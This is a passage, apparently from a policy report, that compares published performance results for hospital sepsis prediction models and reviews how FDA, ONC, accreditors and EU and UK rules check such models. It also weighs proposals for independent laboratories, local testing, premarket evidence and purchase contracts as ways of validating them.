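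Even two prediction-level figures may not be comparable. The locally trained model at Mass General Brigham had an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, far above the 0.62 at Tufts. For the Tufts figure, Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital for the same time. When an analysis combines all hours, giving higher scores soon after admission, when sepsis is most common, can also raise a model's AUROC. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the method of calculation and not from local training.

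### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on Sepsis-3 at Mass General Brigham, then tested it on two other sepsis definitions without retraining. The warning times and PPVs below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 (federal quality measure) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
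| Adult Sepsis Event (CDC surveillance) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPV was highest for the definition used in training. The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, probably because that definition relies on abnormal vital signs and organ dysfunction, which the model can take directly from the record. Warning times differ partly because each definition places the onset of sepsis at a different time. A vendor could therefore advertise a warning time of either 1.4 or 4.5 hours for the same model.

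The choice of sepsis definition matters to a hospital because the federal government judges its sepsis care by SEP-1. If the hospital trains the model on Sepsis-3, staff would assess about 15 flagged patients to find one who meets the SEP-1 definition. Training on SEP-1 might reduce that number, but Dutta and colleagues did not test this.

Under Sepsis-3, a quarter of the patients the model correctly flagged had less than an hour's warning. At the threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of all visits, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals, of which about 29 involved sepsis. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold, and the predicted risks were poorly calibrated even though the model was trained on local patients.

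Small hospitals benefited from belonging to a larger system. The model had an AUROC of 0.89 at the two critical access hospitals, about the same as at the academic and community hospitals. But sepsis affected only 0.9% of visits to the critical access hospitals, and a summary measure of PPV across thresholds was 0.12 there, half the figure for the academic hospitals.

Like Wong and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues found little sign that the model relied on doctors' suspicion of sepsis. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they discarded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test. The summary measure of PPV rose in this last analysis, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients and that they may have been harder to tell apart.

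### How much of the improvement came from local training

The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63 for version 1 in 2021 and 0.82 for version 2 in 2026, but the difference does not measure the effect of local training. The 2021 study used a different definition of sepsis and an earlier group of patients, and it did not exclude cases that lacked a blood count. Changing only which predictions were counted moved version 1's AUROC at Michigan from 0.47 to 0.87.

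Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running version 1 silently on the same patients as version 2.

| Result across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2, locally trained |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PPV when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every system and every threshold. The comparison somewhat favours version 2, because the researchers defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained to predict. Staff also saw version 2's alerts and may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics in response. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels, so this effect was probably small.

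The comparison shows that replacing version 1 was worthwhile, but not which change was responsible, because Epic changed the algorithm, the sepsis definition, the inputs and the training data at the same time. All four health systems trained version 2 locally, so Wong and colleagues could not determine how it would have performed without local training.

The Tufts study gives the best clue because Tuttle and colleagues used version 2 without local training. The model's patient-level AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four systems and within the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic found at the three systems that supplied the original training data. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the redesign, so a hospital could get it without local training.

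Local training may still have reduced false alarms. Tufts and Mass General Brigham are both in the Boston area and had similar sepsis rates, 3.3% and 2.9%. With the threshold set to catch about 60% of cases, the PPV was 14.5% at Tufts, without local training, and 20% at Mass General Brigham, with it. By these figures, the model wrongly flagged about 12% of patients without sepsis at Tufts and about 7% at Mass General Brigham. The two teams measured organ dysfunction differently, and Tufts counted only alerts in the last eight hours before sepsis, so the true benefit could be smaller.

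Local training did not make version 2 dependable on its own. After training, hospitals still needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases, and most alerts were still false. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether patients did better.

A hospital could measure the benefit of local training by running version 2 silently, as Wong and colleagues did with version 1, and comparing the general and locally trained models on the same patients. It could then judge whether the gain justifies the work of mapping inputs, computing labels and retraining the model as its patients change.

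## What approval and certification schemes check today

Hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not cleared it. Several schemes now apply to models of this kind. FDA device review and the federal certification of health record software are product certification, which attests that a product meets a standard. The newer private schemes mostly offer organisation certification, which attests that a hospital manages its models properly.

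### Which models FDA treats as medical devices

In US law, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and FDA can require its maker to get permission before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software, but only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
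2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains how FDA interprets these conditions. The current version of the guidance is dated January 29, 2026, and its examples include several kinds of prediction model.

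| Tool | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alert for sepsis or stroke based on the patient's record | Device |
| Alert for deterioration based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Device |
| Prediction that a heart failure patient will need hospital care, from daily readings | Device |
| Risk of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Device |
| Longer-term risk of such an event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
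| Risk of death or complications 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |

Urgency accounts for most of the difference. FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act quickly has no time to review how the software reached its answer, so a sepsis alert fails the fourth condition. FDA also regards a routine blood pressure reading as medical information but hourly readings as a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern fails the first condition. A sepsis model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes from the latest vital signs could therefore fail both conditions.

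The long-term scores avoid FDA enforcement because of a concession the agency made in January 2026. A tool that gives a single answer instead of a list of options strictly fails the third condition, but FDA now says it will not enforce the rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. National Law Review points out that FDA has not explained how it will decide when only one option is appropriate. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

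Readmission models differ in which of FDA's examples they resemble. A score that a hospital calculates once, at discharge, from age, diagnoses and past admissions resembles the transplant score, while a tool that follows a patient's daily readings at home and warns of a coming admission resembles the heart failure example.

Software makers that want to use the exemption must also explain their product. FDA recommends that they describe the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies in plain language, and that the software flag each patient's missing inputs. FDA gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. Clinicians would have time to consider its suggestions, but the tool is still a device, partly because its maker does not disclose how the cases were spread across sites, so clinicians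 cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

A maker decides whether its software meets the four conditions without having to ask FDA first, and the guidance is not legally binding. The list of examples therefore shows which models FDA believes it can regulate, but a sepsis alert in use at a hospital may never have gone through FDA review.

### What FDA clearance requires

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective. For software that analyses patient data, the evidence is often a test on past records. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, which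 requires direct evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials.

In April 2024 FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, through the De Novo route. The tool combines up to 22 inputs, including blood markers of infection and inflammation, and places the patient in one of four risk groups. Its AUROC for sepsis was 0.85 in the development data and 0.81 in an external validation. It is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. A ward alert, by contrast, should warn staff before they suspect anything. Makers of later sepsis tools can use the ImmunoScore as a predicate if their intended use is the same.

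Clearance rarely involves evidence that patients benefit. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and published papers for studies of any of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
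| Tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The search would have missed unregistered trials, and it did not count the tests on past records that manufacturers submit to FDA. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology, where many tools do a limited job, such as measuring a structure in an image, and may not need a trial of patient outcomes. That exception does not apply to deterioration or sepsis models, because the only reason to use them is that earlier warning should help patients. Lunde also found that most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients, and often left out vulnerable people.

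FDA review is required for devices, but it assesses the product and does not include a test at the hospital that will use the model. The manufacturer chooses the test sites, so a hospital that buys the cleared product receives no evidence about its own patients unless it was one of those sites.

### Changes after clearance

A manufacturer needs a new clearance if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Refitting a sepsis model on new records could easily do that. If the rule applied to every refit, a vendor whose 95 customers each train their own version might need 95 clearances, plus another each time a hospital retrained.

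In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their applications. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can also allow versions to differ between hospitals.

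A plan for a sepsis model might let each hospital refit the parameters, using the same inputs and algorithm, once it has 300 local sepsis cases. The refitted version could replace the general one only if it detected at least 75% of cases in more recent patients and had a higher positive predictive value than the general version. A hospital that met these conditions could switch at once. The vendor would need a new clearance to add nurses' notes as an input, because the plan would not cover that change. FDA would review the method once but would not normally see each hospital's results.

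The rules are less clear for a hospital that builds or retrains a model itself. FDA does not require licensed practitioners to register with the agency if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. It is uncertain whether a health system with nine hospitals counts as such a practice.

FDA also relies on reports of harm after a device goes on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This reporting works poorly for prediction models. At the threshold Mass General Brigham studied, its sepsis model missed 18% of cases while working as designed, so a missed case does not look like a malfunction. A gradual loss of calibration causes no obvious harm and would be unlikely to appear in these reports.

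### The labels on certified record software

The federal health technology office, ONC, runs a separate scheme that certifies EHR software. ONC describes the scheme as voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for electronic records, so vendors have a strong reason to seek certification.

ONC (2024) extended the scheme to predictive tools in a rule that took effect in February 2024. According to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), vendors did not have to include such tools in their software, but those that did had to give users a set of facts about each tool, called source attributes. The information had to be in plain language, and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that vendors could show it directly or through a link. The new criterion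 applied from January 1, 2025 (ONC, *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet*, 2023).

The rule had 31 source attributes for predictive tools, often called a model card:

| Group | Number | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The developer, who paid for the work, what the tool produces and what type of output it is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
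| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, how well they represented patients, whether inputs included facts such as race or sex, and how relevant the data were to the place of use |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | The outside data, who did the testing, which patients it covered and how it worked |
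| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in the vendor's own data and in outside data, and any studies of effects on outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the vendor or hospital checks accuracy and fairness over time and in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the tool is revised, and how faults are corrected |

These attributes covered many of the problems that hospitals had with Epic's first sepsis model. A hospital could have looked up who had tested the model and on which patients. But the rule set no minimum performance, and for several attributes, including those on external validation and performance in local data, a vendor could state that it had no information. A model that nobody had tested outside its training hospitals could therefore appear in certified software, as long as the vendor disclosed this on the label. The certifying bodies checked that the software could display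 the attributes but did not test the models.

The rule also required vendors to analyse the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, including risks to validity, fairness, safety and privacy, and to take steps to reduce them. Vendors had to set policies for handling the data, publish a summary, and keep the attributes and the risk practices up to date.

ONC has now withdrawn these requirements, mainly because it judged that clinicians rarely opened the labels. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14, revises seven and keeps 39. The article lists the display of source attributes, the risk management practices and the duty to keep both current among the provisions removed. ONC published the rule on October 28, 2026, and it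 takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office.

From that date, a hospital will get this information only if a vendor volunteers it or the hospital asks for it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recommends that purchase contracts require vendors to supply the 31 attributes, and to supply them again with every update. It also notes that many decision support tools fall outside FDA review, which leaves the federal rule against discrimination in health care as their only federal safeguard. Since May 2025, that rule has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Because the rule addresses only discrimination, a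 hospital could comply while using a sepsis model that performs equally badly for every group of patients.

### Certificates for hospitals

The Joint Commission is a private non-profit that accredits most US hospitals, and many hospitals use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that clinicians founded to promote responsible use of AI (Joint Commission, 2025). The two organisations issued joint guidance on September 17. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) lists its seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

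The Joint Commission's guidance asks hospitals to have policies on local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance in partnership with Coalition for Health*. Of the national schemes for whole hospitals, it comes closest to the recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues proposed in 2023.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certification, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that it is open to US hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems. The standards cover five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation of performance, and education and transparency. Hospitals do not need the certification to keep their ordinary accreditation.

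The Joint Commission's AI certification covers the hospital and does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy adds that the programme does not evaluate whether a particular use is appropriate. A certified hospital should have a way to discover that only 5% of its sepsis alerts are correct, but the certificate does not give the public that figure. Two certified hospitals could also use the same model with very different results.

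Hackensack Meridian Health, a large health system in New Jersey, was the first to earn the certification. It announced this on July 29 and said the review covered safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). A system of that size can afford specialists who know how to test a model. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that organisations at any stage of AI governance can adopt the standards. That may be true of policies and staff training, but a small hospital with good policies would still have too few sepsis cases to test a model.

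URAC, a non-profit accreditor best known for its work with pharmacies and health plans, opened a voluntary accreditation for health care AI in 2025. It has separate tracks for organisations that develop AI tools and those that use them, so unlike the Joint Commission's scheme, it can accredit vendors. Like the Joint Commission, URAC assesses how an organisation works, through its policies and records of testing and monitoring, so accrediting a vendor does not certify the positive predictive value of its sepsis model.

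In 2024 the American College of Radiology, a professional association, launched ARCH-AI, a voluntary programme that recognises radiology facilities that manage AI soundly. A facility must have a governance group, list the algorithms it uses, test each one on site before clinical use, and continue to monitor them. It can also send results to a national registry, Assess-AI, which compares an algorithm's output with the radiologist's report and shows the facility how its figures compare with those of others.

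The registry is the only part of these US schemes in which an outside body regularly receives performance data from the hospitals using the AI. It works because radiologists write a report on every scan, so each AI result can be compared with one. Sepsis models have no equivalent report. A sepsis registry would need an outcome label computed the same way at every hospital, a rule for whether to count patients or predictions, and a way to account for cases that staff prevented because of an alert.

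### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a prediction model that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, and under the 2017 device regulation most such software needs a review by an independent inspection body. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation and keep collecting data after sale, but the inspectors do not test the model at each hospital. A hospital may build a model for its own patients without this review if it has a quality management system, documents the model and can justify that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. For example, the training data must take account of the setting in which customers will use the system, and the instructions must state its accuracy. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself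 lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU laws, such as medical devices.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency inherited older European device rules, which let the makers of much decision support software declare its compliance themselves. The agency has said it intends to move much of this software into classes that need outside review. The health service in England also has two compulsory safety standards, one for the makers of health software and one for the organisations that install it. A hospital that installs a sepsis model has to name a clinician responsible for its safety, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. False reassurance from a missed alert would belong in that log. But the standard sets no minimum AUROC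 or PPV, and a hospital can meet it without first running the model silently on its own patients.

### Checks that no scheme makes

The table compares the US schemes with the checks that the earlier experiments suggest a ward prediction model needs. None of these schemes makes the checks in the last four rows, and the European and British rules do not require them either.

| Check | FDA device review | Record software certification, until December 28, 2026 | Joint Commission and URAC | Radiology programme (imaging only) |
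|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the model on suitable patients | Yes, if the maker applies for review | Vendor discloses any results | Through the organisation's own policies | Through the facility's own review |
| Someone showed that patients do better | Rarely | Vendor lists any studies | No | No |
| The hospital has a process for local testing and monitoring | No | No | Yes | Yes |
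| An outside body receives performance data from the hospital of use | Only reports of harm | No | No | Yes, through the registry |
| An outside body checks the hospital's input mappings and outcome labels | No | No | No | No |
| The model meets a minimum PPV and calibration at the hospital of use | No | No | No | No |
| Competing models face a test with the same outcome definition and counting method | No | No | No | No |
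| Tests of ward alerts count only predictions made before clinicians acted | No | No | No | No |

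## Who should check the models

Under current schemes, nobody outside a hospital is responsible for measuring how well its sepsis or readmission model works. People who think somebody should be responsible disagree about who. Some want a national network of laboratories to test models for everyone. Others would leave testing to each hospital, require vendors to prove to a regulator that their models work before selling them, or rely on hospitals to demand evidence in purchase contracts.

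### A national network of laboratories

Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed the laboratories in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024). They saw a gap between having guidance on how to evaluate medical AI and applying it to actual models. The nine authors included Micky Tripathi, who then led ONC; Troy Tazbaz, who then led FDA's work on digital health; and Brian Anderson, who soon became the first chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI).

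The best argument for laboratories is that one good test can serve hundreds of hospitals. Hundreds were already using Epic's first sepsis model before the Michigan study showed how it performed outside Epic's own evaluation. A laboratory with records from several health systems could have computed the Sepsis-3 label itself, counted only the predictions made before treatment began, and published the results before most of those hospitals bought the model. It could also have run competing models on the same patients, a comparison few hospitals can make. And it could report how much performance varies between health systems, which would warn buyers about a model that does well on average but poorly at some of them.

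CHAI took up the idea. It had more than 1,500 member organisations, including hospital systems, technology companies and government agencies, and expected about 30 laboratories to be set up in 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* (2024). Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* named Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford as likely hosts. CHAI planned for the laboratories to evaluate models before deployment, during implementation and afterwards, outside any government regulatory process. It also planned to certify the laboratories and, according to CHAI's *Our goal*, publish report cards on the models in a public registry.

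### What became of the laboratories

Critics quickly pointed to conflicts of interest. Reader (2024) reported that small companies and their investors were worried because the universities likely to host laboratories develop their own AI or work with large technology companies. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said some of the proposed reviewers ran AI incubators whose products could compete with those they reviewed. A laboratory could reduce this problem by refusing to test rivals of its host's products, but large academic centres have so many partnerships that they might have few models left to test.

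Testing fees would also burden small developers more. If a laboratory charged $100,000 per test, a vendor with 100 customers would pay $1,000 per customer, while a start-up with two would pay $50,000. Both would pay again whenever an update required a new test.

The most serious technical objection is that a laboratory's patients may not resemble the buyer's. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model, the PPV was 25% at Emory and 13% at Michigan, even though each health system had trained the model on its own patients. If a laboratory had tested the model only on Emory's records, Michigan would have expected about half as many false alarms per true alarm as it got. Testing at more sites would help a laboratory show the range of results, but a hospital would still not know where in that range it would fall.

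According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Shah and colleagues listed options for checking models, including local laboratories, laboratories run by the government or commercial firms, and support for developers to test their products locally. They suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

The plan also lost support in government. Tripathi left office with the Biden administration in January 2025. That October, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, told Politico that the department did not support CHAI, and officials objected to large companies and health systems setting rules for their smaller competitors.

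The network of 30 laboratories does not appear to have opened. In 2025 CHAI launched a registry of model cards, but developers fill in the cards themselves. Neither that registry nor the guidance CHAI issued with the Joint Commission gives a hospital an independent measurement of a model's performance.

### Testing by each hospital

Supporters of recurring local validation, such as Youssef and colleagues, would leave testing to each hospital, because only a test there includes its own patients, code mappings, alert threshold and staff. This is compatible with laboratory testing, since a hospital could use a laboratory's results to decide which models to test locally. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both the local validation proposal and the laboratory proposal.

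The main objection to having hospitals check the models is that many cannot do the work. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said in 2024 that he did not believe any US health system was capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical use. The studies at Michigan and Mass General Brigham show that his claim was too strong, at least for single models, but those were research projects at large academic institutions.

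The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospitals' information technology. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025) and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them on their own health system's data for accuracy, and 44% for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals therefore used predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy, and more than a third without reporting a local test of bias.

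ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gives higher figures. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their record software, and that 82% of those had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may not have counted evaluations in the same way, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Both rely on hospitals' own accounts, and neither shows what the evaluations involved, so a hospital that looked at a vendor's dashboard and one that ran a model silently for five months could both have answered yes.

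Use of predictive AI varied greatly with the type of hospital. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market-leading record software used it, compared with 50% of those with other vendors' software. The share was 86% among members of multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent hospitals. Small, rural and critical access hospitals were also less likely to use it. Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals that belonged to a system, had high operating margins or built their own models. The hospitals least likely to test purchased models were therefore those with the least money and expertise to do so.

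Even with enough money, a small hospital would have too few cases for a precise test. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had about 51 sepsis cases each in five and a half months. If a model caught 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 47% to 73%. Such a hospital could not tell a model that misses about half of cases from one that misses little more than a quarter. Combining the results of ten similar hospitals would narrow the interval to about 56% to 64%, but the average might not match the model's sensitivity at any one of them.

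### Evidence before sale

A regulator could instead require the developer to prove that a model works before anyone uses it. This would protect patients at hospitals without an AI committee or analysts. The company that profits from the model would pay for the evidence, and competitors could not undercut it by skipping this work. European law already takes this approach to most diagnostic software, and the FDA takes it to urgent alerts such as those for sepsis.

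Ratwani, Classen and Longhurst (2024), in *The Compelling Need for Shared Responsibility of AI Oversight*, draw on lessons from certifying health record software to call for rigorous testing and certification of AI, with responsibility shared between developers and users. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that federal oversight was already weak when the government began weakening it further. It says that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices that FDA had cleared.

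That figure is also a reason not to rely on a regulator, because it shows how little evidence clearance requires in practice. Requiring more evidence would be expensive. Suppose 15% of patients with sepsis die and a good alert would prevent one in ten of those deaths. A trial with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would need about 17,000 patients with sepsis. Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals would take about 16 months to see that many. The trial would have to be larger if it randomised whole wards, which is often necessary because staff who see alerts for some patients may treat the others differently. A start-up could not easily pay for that, and the model might change before the trial ended.

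A cheaper requirement would be a test on past records from hospitals that the developer did not choose. The test would catch a badly defined outcome or a model that depends on doctors' orders, but it would not show whether alerts save lives. The requirement also would not cover models that a hospital builds for itself or models outside FDA's definition of a device.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* recommends risk-based standards for AI devices once they are in use. A regulator that required vendors to collect results from their customers could find a failing model without making every developer run a large trial first.

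### Contracts and competition

In 2026, the US government stopped requiring record vendors to display source attributes, the 31 facts about each predictive tool. ONC explained why at length in its proposed rule of December 2025.

Its first reason was that nobody read the labels. Vendors had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use them during care. ONC said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute, or that the labels had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong in 2024 to assume that hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

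Its second reason was that the labels were not producing the expected benefits, while vendors reported that the requirements were costly and held back innovation. When ONC introduced the labels, it estimated that they would save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone, by leading hospitals to choose more sensitive models. One costly duty was to support predictive tools that used any item in the national core data set, including the type of a patient's phone number, which a model is unlikely to need.

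ONC also accepted the vendors' complaint that the rule was unfair because it bound companies that sold certified record software but not the many other companies selling similar AI, and ONC had no power to bind them all. Finally, ONC cited a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to review AI rules made under the previous administration's order on safe AI, although ONC had proposed the labels six months before that earlier order.

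According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave similar reasons in the final rule and also said that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Thomas Keane, who leads ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling." ONC argues in the rule that lower barriers to certification will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice.

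On this view, a hospital can refuse to buy a model unless the vendor discloses how it was trained. It can also ask for more than the labels contained, such as a silent trial on its own patients with the right to cancel if the PPV is too low. Vendors with good evidence would have a reason to advertise it. Some voluntary disclosure already exists. RSNA, the main North American radiology society, runs a website where developers of imaging AI can publish model cards.

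The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. Pennic reports that this is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity, and it covers all 14 deleted criteria and seven revised ones. The estimate therefore does not isolate the cost of the labels, and it cannot be compared with the $3 billion once expected from better sepsis models.

### Who reads a label

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the labels opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers, and that a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams are the ones who need the labels. These teams would read a label before the hospital bought or switched on a tool, and later compare it with the tool's actual results. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement.

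The commenters have the better argument about who reads the labels. Counting clicks in the record software during care would miss a committee that reads a label once, perhaps in a document the vendor sent. The labels had been required for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop them, and nobody was responsible for recording whether hospitals used them. The evidence that clinicians ignored them came from the vendors who paid for them. ONC still has a point about results, since its critics have not documented a case in which a label led a hospital to reject or retest a model.

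The organisations that would have to negotiate the contracts were among those asking to keep federal requirements. The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other organisations, opposed removing the model cards, TechTarget reported. Premier, which negotiates purchases for hospitals, asked ONC to keep baseline safeguards for AI transparency. MGMA, a medical practice association, warned that without a clear framework, practices could face more evaluation work and liability, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*. AMIA (2026), which represents specialists in medical informatics, supported the rule's aims but cautioned that removing AI transparency criteria could create unintended risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the model cards to nutrition labels, because they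 describe the data behind a tool and so help buyers see whether it may be biased.

Competition is also weaker than the argument for contracts assumes. Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models used ones from their record vendor. Replacing record software is a huge project, so a hospital is unlikely to do it over a poor sepsis alert. A large health system can threaten to buy the alert from another company, but a small hospital has little bargaining power and may have nobody who knows which questions to ask. This lack of choice also makes labels less useful, although a hospital can still use one to decide whether to switch a tool on, retrain it or test it more carefully.

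Contracts also tend to keep results private. If one hospital finds that most of its sepsis alerts are false, its contract gives it no reason to tell other hospitals. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval shows what a powerful purchaser can find, although the pilot's tools make payment decisions and do not predict illness. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and staff review raised the total to 84%, so people overturned more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The public learned of the compliance demands only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

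### Sharing the work

None of the four approaches fully solves the problem of hospitals that buy a model but cannot test it. Their vendor or a larger partner could run the test, but a vendor would be judging its own product, so someone independent would need to set the method and see the results.

Health care organisations have asked the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, support governance and help them evaluate AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

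## What a national validation and certification standard would need to provide

A national standard would need to provide an agreed test for prediction models and rules for what happens after a model passes. Without an agreed test, a laboratory, a regulator and a hospital could each test the same sepsis model and publish results that can't be compared. The United States has no national standard, and no single body coordinates federal oversight of hospital AI, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

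| Element | A failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Fixed outcome and time of prediction | Epic reported an AUROC of at least 0.76 for its first sepsis model, using billing codes. Michigan found 0.63, using clinical criteria. |
| Required measures | Epic's second model had an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, but staff would have had 24 false alerts for every true one |
| Results for every test site | The second model's PPV was 13% at Michigan and 26% in Oregon |
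| Machine-readable list of inputs | Stanford's data made it look as if most patients had just taken an antibiotic |
| Local acceptance test | A model for children's wards did no better than guessing at a Washington hospital |
| Monitoring limits | EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 7.6% when 2.8% of patients died |
| Rules for retraining | Refitting a lung transplant model on about 60 deaths lowered its AUROC from 0.603 to 0.570 |
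| Named responsibility and incident reports | Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first model before the Michigan researchers published their test |

Ko (2026), a physician in Taiwan, arrives at a similar list for predictive AI, including the prediction horizon, calibration, thresholds, drift, external validation and alert burden.

### One outcome and one moment of prediction

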